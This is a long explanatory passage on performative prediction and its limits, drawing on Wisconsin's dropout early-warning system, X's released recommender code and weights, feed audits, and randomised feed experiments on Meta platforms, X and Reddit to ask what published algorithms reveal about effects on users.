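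### Learning from a pilot

An organisation that wants evidence of how people will respond to its model might try it on a small group first. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how much worse a model can do in the whole population than in a sample when the sample, the population or both may react to it. They assume a well-behaved loss and a cap on how sharply the data can respond, but they don't assume that the response takes any particular form.

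Part of their limit is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the predictions, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it if that share stays the same. In the worst case, people in the pilot make the predictions come true, while the rest of the population makes them fail. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that changing people's outcomes trades off against learning from them.

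The researchers illustrate this with a job centre that uses predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. In German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 people, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature after two weeks. If these changes are treated as responses to a model, the loss in the wider population could exceed the loss in the sample by up to about 0.3 under the theorem, with 0.29 coming from the response and 0.01 from sampling. For comparison, predicting a 50% chance of long-term unemployment for everyone would produce a loss of 0.69 on the same scale. The actual gap could be far smaller, since the theorem covers the worst case. A real application would also need records of past predictions, which the researchers note are usually unavailable.

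Feedback also makes it harder to say how uncertain an estimate is. When a company retrains a model on data that the previous version influenced, errors in the previous version carry over into the new one. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive a formula for how this uncertainty builds up. For a model with one parameter it takes the form

V_next = r²V + σ².

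Here V is the variance of the current estimate, σ² is the new sampling error, and r is how far the retrained model moves when the deployed model moves by one unit. In the earlier school example r was 0.2, so the inherited errors add only about 4% to the variance. If r were 0.9 and σ² stayed the same, the variance would eventually be more than five times σ². A standard 95% confidence interval that ignored the inherited errors would then contain the true value only about 61% of the time. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, leaving out inherited uncertainty likewise made almost no difference when feedback was mild, but produced intervals that were too narrow when it was strong.

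If the company doesn't know how the data respond to its model, it can use Gao and colleagues' method to estimate the response by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and comparing the resulting data. The method alters one parameter at a time, which might be practical for a tax rate or a credit cutoff but would be infeasible for a network with billions of weights.

### Wisconsin's early-warning system

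Records from Wisconsin's public schools illustrate these difficulties. In 2012 the state's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance and family income, to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labels pupils as low, moderate or high risk, and school counsellors use the labels mainly to decide which new pupils to look at first. For *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) obtained nearly a decade of data and models from the department, so they knew far more about the system than outsiders usually do.

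They first checked its accuracy on about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The score ranked a pupil who graduated on time above one who didn't about 80% of the time. But the scores were seriously skewed by race. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of others who were equally at risk.

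None of this shows whether the system helped anyone. If schools had helped every pupil labelled high risk to graduate, the label would have looked badly wrong. The scores did understate pupils' chances of graduating, but either successful help or a poorly calibrated model could have caused that.

The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled a pupil high risk if the result was below 0.785. To estimate the effect, the researchers compared pupils up to 0.01 above and below this cutoff, in districts that had logged in to see the scores at least once a year.

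| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A five-point increase would be substantial, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect or slight harm. When the researchers doubled the width of the band around the cutoff, the estimate for the high-risk label fell to 2.4 points. The comparison covers only pupils near the cutoff, so the label could have had a different effect on those at much greater risk.

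The researchers then tried the approach of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. They trained one model to predict graduation from the pupils' features and another from the features plus the system's own predictions. If the predictions had affected graduation, the second model might have done better, but the two performed almost identically. This is only weak evidence that the predictions had no effect, because each year's system was deterministic. Predictions for pupils with the same features varied only because the state retrained the system each year, and Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that this variation may not have been random enough for the test to work.

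Little is known about what schools did with the labels. About two-thirds of districts logged in each year from 2018 to 2021. The state recommended attending to high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on the help pupils then received. A high-risk label might have led to weekly tutoring in one school and no extra help in another.

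More accurate predictions might not have made much difference either. Perdomo and colleagues built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as class results and local income, and compared it with one that also used facts about each pupil. Of the 11% of pupils whom the simpler model ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of the equivalent group for the fuller model. If help raised each of these pupils' chances of graduating by five percentage points, offering it to either group would produce the same number of extra graduates, but the records can't show whether it would work equally well for both. The researchers conclude that identifying the pupils who need help is comparatively easy, and that Wisconsin's main difficulty is finding help that reliably improves their prospects.

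## How much does a recommender's published code say about what people are shown?

Wisconsin's early-warning system gave each pupil one of three labels, whereas a social media feed gives each user a different selection from millions of posts and changes it through the day. Any forecast of a feed's social effects depends on what people see, and finding that out is a large task. X (Twitter until July 2023) is a good test of how much published code helps, because the company has released code for its feed several times and researchers have separately recorded what the feed selects for its users.

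### How an engagement-based feed works

Many platforms train their recommender systems to predict engagement, such as likes, replies, shares and time spent, and then rank posts by those predictions. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes Twitter's 2023 system as a standard example of the type most major platforms use.

The newer system that X (2026) documents builds a feed in stages. To gather candidates, a component named Thunder first collects recent posts from the accounts a user follows, while another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

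Phoenix also contains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. For each remaining post, the transformer estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, follow its author and so on. It also estimates the probability of unwelcome reactions, such as blocking the author, reporting the post or tapping "not interested". The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

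score = Σ weight × P(action).

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed, subject to some later adjustments. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces X's August 2026 code, reports that a request starts with a few thousand candidates and ends with 35 posts.

In that version of the code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and "not interested" −43.2. Suppose the system is choosing between a travel magazine's beach photo and a columnist's attack on a politician. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores count only these three actions.

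| Post and viewer | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach photo, either viewer | 10% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.048 |
| Attack, first viewer | 4% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.077 |
| Attack, second viewer | 4% | 2% | 0.3% | −0.010 |

The first viewer sees the attack above the photo, although she is less than half as likely to like it, because a reply has ten times the weight of a like. The second viewer sees the photo first, though the two viewers differ only by a fifth of a percentage point in their chance of tapping "not interested". Someone with only the formula and the weights could not tell which post either viewer would see first, because the probabilities come from a network trained on users' past behaviour.

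### What Twitter published in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The code showed how the system gathered tweets from various sources and passed them to machine-learning models for scoring, but Fortune (2023) reported that it did not define those models.

Narayanan explains that Twitter's models learn to rank tweets from records of how users engaged with earlier ones, and that Twitter could not release the models or the records without violating users' privacy. It did release code for training such models, and suggested that people try it on simulated data. An engineer could learn from this code how to build a recommender, but nobody could use it to find out why a particular user saw a particular tweet, or what kinds of content the system tended to favour.

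Twitter also uses classifiers to detect tweets that break its rules. For most kinds of violation, it withheld even the training code because people might have used it to game the system. That left a large gap in what outsiders could learn about what people are shown, since platforms increasingly show borderline posts to fewer people instead of removing them.

Narayanan thinks the list of weights was the most important thing Twitter revealed, but it wasn't in the code. Twitter adjusts the weights so often that it stores them elsewhere, and it had to publish them separately. A reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered counted for as much as 75, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The list also showed that negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds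 by marking tweets they didn't want.

The published code showed that Twitter gave its paying subscribers an advantage by multiplying the scores of their tweets. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* (2023), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, explains that the boost could double a tweet's score among people who didn't follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. The gain in reach could have been less than double or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet, and Narayanan calls it completely incorrect to conclude that subscribers reached two to four times as many people.

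Some invented numbers show how both are possible. Suppose a user's feed has room only for tweets that score above 0.05. Doubling a score of 0.02 gives 0.04, and the user still never sees the tweet. Doubling 0.03 gives 0.06, and the tweet appears. A tweet that scored 0.10 would have appeared anyway, though lower down. Doubling the score therefore adds a viewer in one of these three cases, and how often that case occurs depends on what else people have posted that day.

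Readers' reactions can then enlarge the difference. Suppose that without the boost, 100 people see a tweet at first, and every ten viewers bring in five more by reposting it. The total is 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, or 200 viewers. Now suppose the boost doubles the first audience to 200 and also lifts the reposts in other people's feeds, so that every ten viewers bring in eight more. The total becomes 200 + 160 + 128 and so on, or 1,000 viewers, five times as many from a doubled score. If nobody had reposted the tweet, the total would only have gone from 100 to 200. An analyst can read the multiplier in the code but has to observe readers to learn how often they repost. Narayanan concludes that only Twitter could know the real gain, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

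Twitter's engineers evidently wanted to measure exposure. CSMaP, a New York University centre, reports that the released code included a routine for counting how often the system served tweets from specific groups of users, and that Twitter then deleted it from the public version. Around the same time, the company was making such counting harder for others. Narayanan notes that it had fired its algorithmic transparency team and had all but ended the limited research that outsiders could do through its data interface. In another piece, *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, CSMaP judged that publishing the code in this context was little more than show.

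### The releases of 2026

X released the code for a largely new system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the 2023 version, engineers had defined hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a tweet contained an image and how many followers its author had. The new ranker is a transformer based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's xAI, and learns from each user's history which posts are relevant. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, X withheld the transformer's parameters, its training data and the weights given to different user actions. X had published action weights in 2023 but left them out this time "for security reasons", Engadget reports.

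Replacing hand-written rules with a network made the code less informative about what people are shown. Anyone can read a rule that lowers the rank of tweets without images, but if a trained network has the same effect, a reader needs its parameters even to look for it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that more of the decisions now happen in networks that even X's own engineers do not understand. He called the release "redacted" and said outsiders could not use it for auditing. The missing data may have been an even greater obstacle than the missing parameters. In his analysis of the earlier system, Narayanan points out that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave much more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because any such algorithm picks up the patterns of user behaviour in its data.

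Later releases filled some of these gaps. In May X added a small trained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run. A much fuller release on 13 August included the weights, the code for training and running the full Phoenix model, and many of the rules that hide posts. X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether the platform was limiting their reach and whether the system was fair, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that the August release, like the 2023 training code, came with synthetic data instead of real users' records.

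Many users soon misread the weights. A report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, so they concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes. The next day X added an explanation to the code. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X explained that a report is, on average, over a thousand times less likely than a like, so for a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Nobody could have worked this out from the weights alone, because it depends on how rarely users report posts.

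The August code does reveal a good deal about how X ranks posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that X makes after computing the weighted sum. If an author has several candidate posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and any later ones at least 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. X may also move one post from a little-known author up to around fifteenth place in the feed. It applies stricter safety rules when showing users posts from accounts they don't follow, so it can hide a post from most users while the author's followers still see it. This explains the common complaint that an author's regular readers keep responding but new ones stop arriving. Users can now confirm from the code that this mechanism exists, but to learn whether it affected their own posts, they would need the labels X had given them. X began testing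 a tool that lets some users download a summary of these labels.

Published settings also go out of date. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists five successive weights for "not interested" between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. Over the same months, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Mick also found a new rule under which posts that fish for replies get no credit for them, but couldn't confirm that it was in force because the public code lacked the last switch controlling it.

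### What a complete release would settle

One objection is that these releases are too incomplete to show anything about the limits of transparency. According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, even the August version lacks Phoenix's trained parameters, the searchable indexes of posts, the advertising auction and some of the cutoffs in the safety rules. Readers also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check this, TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

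The objection is fair as far as it goes. The difficulty of explaining X's rankings from its public code is mostly a result of what the company has left out, and a fuller release would reduce it. To find out what would still be unknown, we can suppose that X published everything, including the parameters, every user's history and a complete log of past feeds, and that outsiders had confirmed that the live system was the same. (Privacy rules this out in practice, though approved researchers might get something close to it.)

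| Question | Would a complete release answer it? |
|---|---|
| Where does this post rank for this user, given the user's history and the competing posts? | Yes |
| For users with the same history, does the system score one party's posts above similar posts from another? | Yes, by running the model on both |
| What did users see last month? | Yes, from the logs |
| What will people post next month, and whom will they follow? | No |
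| What will users click on and reply to? | Partly, from the model's own estimates |
| How much further would a post travel if X doubled its score? | Only with assumptions about how readers and authors react |

The top half of the table covers much of what critics of the platform want to know, including whether it favours a political side. According to heise online, the January release left that question open. Anyone with the trained model could test this directly, without a theory of society. A finding of bias would be important whatever its effects on opinion.

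The row about clicks and replies needs more explanation because Phoenix's outputs are themselves forecasts of how people will behave. If the forecasts are accurate, an analyst who has the parameters can use the model to estimate who is likely to reply to what. But each forecast concerns one person's reaction to one post. The design prevents the transformer from comparing candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on what else is in the batch and is easy to store and reuse. No output therefore describes how a person would respond to a month of angrier feeds, or to a feed in which all their friends had become angrier too. Since the network was trained on behaviour under earlier rankings, its forecasts may also become inaccurate once a new ranking changes what people post.

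Authors are one reason to expect such changes. After the January release, advice on how to exploit the algorithm spread quickly on X, and one such post had more than 350,000 views, according to Engadget. Thickstun said that nobody could draw such conclusions from the code X had released. The advice could still have changed what people wrote, because authors act on their beliefs about the ranking, true or not. Mick reports that by December X had labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. People were writing posts to get replies long before 2026, so the labels don't prove that publishing the code made the problem worse. But when X changes the ranking to discourage something authors do, they have a reason to try something else, and no release of today's code and data could include what they will try.

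### What audits found in people's feeds

Researchers can also study what people are shown by auditing a recommender, which doesn't require its code. An audit is a systematic outside test of what a deployed system does, using real users, test accounts or data that users donate. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's feed with 806 users in the United States in February 2023, before Twitter had published any of the recommender's code. The participants came from an online platform for paid work, used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

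Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and covered the page so they couldn't see the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed, which is what the person would have seen without ranking by engagement. Comparing the two sets therefore controls for whom the person chose to follow. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging what emotions each author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it expressed hostility to the other side.

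| Outcome | Difference from the chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

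A standard deviation here measures how much ratings typically vary within the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, which is a simplification, the average tweet in the engagement feed would have been angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological one. For hostility and partisanship, the figure would be about 59%, a noticeable shift that still leaves a lot of overlap between the feeds. Participants' own politics could have influenced their ratings, but the language model GPT-4 also rated the tweets, with broadly the same results.

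Much of this was predictable. Milli and colleagues registered five hypotheses in advance, and four held up, including those on emotion, partisanship and hostility. They drew on studies showing that emotional and hostile tweets tend to get more engagement, so a system that promotes whatever gets engagement should promote such tweets. Knowing the system's stated objective therefore helped predict the direction of several outcomes. But the predictions also relied on evidence from observing users, and the hypotheses covered only the direction of each effect, not its size.

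The hypothesis that failed was about readers' own emotions. The researchers reasoned that platforms test their rankings to see which ones keep users coming back, and that people come back to things that make them feel good, so the engagement feed should leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, anxiety and sadness. Both predictions began from what Twitter was trying to increase, but the one that failed relied on a plausible but wrong assumption about why people come back.

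Anyone who knew the algorithm's objective could have predicted that people would spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, as Twitter's own experiments had shown, but not whether they would value what it picked for them. When Milli and colleagues asked, users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had selected.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the collected tweets that the person had said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. It may also have contained more political tweets that agreed with the reader's views. This is easy to explain afterwards, since people often enjoy agreement, and an analyst might have guessed it from the new objective. But this part of the study was exploratory, and it only rearranged tweets that people had written for the old system. If Twitter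 had switched to ranking by stated preferences, people who write tweets would have had new reasons to write differently, and users might have answered the questions differently once their answers controlled their feeds.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, points the same way. It compared users' feeds with their personal values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 X users completed a survey based on a standard list of 19 values, including humility and hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's "For You" feed, which X ranks, and "Following" feed, which draws on accounts they chose. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in "For You" than posts that matched them.

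The researchers attribute this to users being more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. An analyst could learn from the published formula that X promotes posts likely to get replies, and that an angry reply from the viewer counts as much as a friendly one, but not which posts people reply to. If users mostly replied to posts they agreed with, the same code and weights would fill their feeds with those posts instead.

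Knowing a recommender's objective can lead people to the wrong explanation of its effects, as YouTube shows. Many people suspected that its recommendations drew viewers step by step towards political extremes, which seems a natural result of a system that tries to hold attention. Milli and colleagues summarise later studies, which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through links on other websites or through channels they had already subscribed to. The recommender may still have contributed, but the studies suggest that much of the exposure came from what viewers were already looking for and from links that YouTube's ranking code did not control.

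## Does knowing what people are shown tell us how they will change?

An audit can record every post in a person's feed, but it can't show what the person would have thought with a different feed. To find out, several teams since 2020 have run randomised experiments that changed some people's feeds on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X. The researchers usually knew exactly what they had changed, and often recorded what people saw as a result, so the experiments show how much a forecaster with the same information would still have had to guess.

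Most of these studies measured polarisation. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards supporters of their own party than towards supporters of the other. Issue polarisation is how far apart the two sides are on policy.

### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the platforms' usual ranking. The researchers were academics working with staff of Meta, which owns both platforms. They recruited US adults through invitations at the top of users' feeds, and ran the experiment during the 2020 US election campaign, for three months from 24 September.

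A chronological feed is about as transparent as an algorithm can be, and switching to one greatly changed what people saw. On Facebook, the switch raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and content from the opposing side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

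People also used the platforms less with the chronological feed. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the ranked-feed group. Some people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

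But Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge, and Iyer adds that turnout did not differ either. The researchers suggested that three months might have been too short for attitudes to change. They also pointed out that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the ranking could have influenced which posts those friends shared.

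Other experiments in the same project had similar results. Iyer describes one in which researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook feeds, which cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. In another, they reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports a third experiment, which cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%. This also had no measurable effect on the outcomes the researchers had registered in advance.

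That last result depends on which sources count as untrustworthy. According to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a critique from the University of Technology Sydney, the experiment counted anything that Meta's fact-checking system missed as trustworthy. By one estimate, misleading posts about COVID vaccines that nobody had flagged had 46 times the total impact of those the fact-checkers caught. The experiment may therefore have left most of the misleading content in people's feeds.

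### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

For part of the chronological-feed experiment, the control group did not have Facebook's normal ranking. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit claims of voter fraud and other inflammatory content. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the published study had not mentioned these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of Facebook news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that began on 3 November 2020 and overlapped with the experiment.

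Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, a rough estimate is that the share under normal ranking would have been only about 22% lower than in the chronological feed. This probably overstates the effect of the changes, because the first 40 days came before the election. But Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged at the time, in which case the changes lowered the share by more than 24%.

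The changes could also have affected the findings on attitudes. If Meta's normal ranking made people more hostile to the other party and the emergency version did not, an experiment run under the emergency version would have missed the effect. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal that published the study said in an editorial that the emergency measures might have influenced the study's conclusions.

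Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues replied that this caveat does not cover a control condition that changes midway. Critics have since continued the argument with Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, who co-wrote the study. In their *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, the critics complain that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

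The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. Publishing a dated record of the changes would let researchers work out which ranking they had tested, but it would not show how people would have responded to the normal ranking.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Nearly everyone in the Meta experiment had used a ranked feed for years, so the researchers could test only what happens when the ranking stops. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when it starts, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 X let users choose between its algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. When the study began, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one.

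The researchers recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The experiment ran between July and September 2023, a few months after Twitter published its code, and X had no part in it. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

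People who switched feeds were compared only with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The figures below are differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people who began without it) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people who began with it) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
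| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The estimates are imprecise, though. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on views of Zelensky, for example, runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points. The figures for followed accounts come from the smaller number of participants who shared their X account names. Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with.

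A small sample does not explain why the experiment found no effect of switching off. Three times as many people were in that part of the experiment as in the part that tested switching on, so its estimates are more precise. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If switching off had moved people equally far the other way, the researchers would very probably have detected it.

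Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only about one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one. A forecaster who saw these figures might well have predicted, correctly, that switching the algorithm on would make people's views more conservative. She would probably also have predicted that switching it off would make them more liberal, which didn't happen.

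### Why the order of events matters

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people started following accounts the algorithm showed them and kept following them. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not liberal accounts. People who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they still saw posts from accounts they might have first found through the algorithm.

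The researchers also checked how these new follows changed the chronological feed, which shows only accounts that a person follows and is what people would have seen if they had switched back. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched to the algorithm. This difference didn't exist before the experiment, so the new follows probably caused it. But nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so we don't know whether their opinions would have lasted too.

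An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Suppose Ann and Ben each follow 50 accounts, none run by political activists, and all accounts post equally often. Ben uses the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and follows five activists he finds there. Both then use the chronological feed. About 9% of the posts in Ben's feed now come from activists, compared with none in Ann's, although both feeds show the newest posts first.

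We can write this as two equations. If F is the set of accounts a person follows and E is what they see,

E(now) = R(F(now)),

F(next) = F(now) + accounts added − accounts dropped.

R is the ranking rule, applied to whatever people have posted. A company can publish R, and an analyst who also has a person's list of followed accounts and the available posts can work out exactly what that person is shown (E). But people decide which accounts to add and drop. If they add accounts easily and rarely drop them, switching the algorithm on changes the list, and the list stays changed after the algorithm is switched off. The analyst can't tell from R whether people behave this way.

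Newer models provide part of the answer. The ranker that X released in 2026 estimates how likely a viewer is to follow a post's author, so an analyst with its parameters could reasonably guess which accounts people would follow. She would still need to find out whether they kept following those accounts for years, and whether reading them changed their views about Ukraine. The original theory of performative prediction also leaves out this kind of history.

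Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the people who started on each feed were different. The experiment assigned feeds at random, but people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who began on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that the groups could still have differed in ways they did not measure. For example, people who want more control over what they read might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to an algorithmic one.

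If the explanation about followed accounts is right, it could also explain the Meta results, since users there may have kept the accounts and groups they had found through years of ranking. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook, which removes those accounts as well as the ranking, reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment. But the two platforms also had different owners and users and were studied at different political moments, and the emergency measures further complicated the Meta experiment. So the Meta results are consistent with path dependence but not strong evidence for it.

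### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching from a ranked to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content. They built a browser extension that intercepted a person's feed on X and used a language model to find political posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post counted if it expressed at least four of eight such attitudes. The extension then moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

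The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The first three days were a baseline with no change. At the end, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Participants, including controls | Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
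|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 727 | −91% | +2.1 points | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Hostile posts added | 529 | +23% | −2.5 points | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both results were in the direction the researchers had expected. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while reading, and those who saw more reported more of both, though these differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters said they had noticed no change in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

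The sizes of the effects were harder to predict. Cutting hostile posts by 91% had about as large an effect as increasing them by 23%, in the opposite direction. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the cut should have had about four times the effect of the increase. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be that large. The added posts also came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's own politics, so each may have had more influence than a post that the extension moved down. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how many hostile posts people saw would not have known how much each one mattered.

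The changes had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how many posts they liked and shared. The researchers conclude that platforms might be able to reduce hostility at little commercial cost.

### Five new rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely in a much larger experiment. A panel of experts chose three new ranking algorithms from competition entries, and the organisers added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The study ran for about six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension installed for at least a week, with a control group of 2,729 that kept the platforms' own ranking.

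| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
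| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The researchers compare the fall to undoing about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. All five estimates were in the same direction, but the study was too small to show that any ranker worked better than another.

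The researchers had written these rankers themselves and could inspect every rule, although some rules relied on trained classifiers. One classifier, meant to detect nuance, surprised them by mostly detecting long comments, so they removed it. Knowing more about the classifier's internals might have revealed that problem sooner, but it would have been much less useful for predicting the experiment's other surprises, which were about people.

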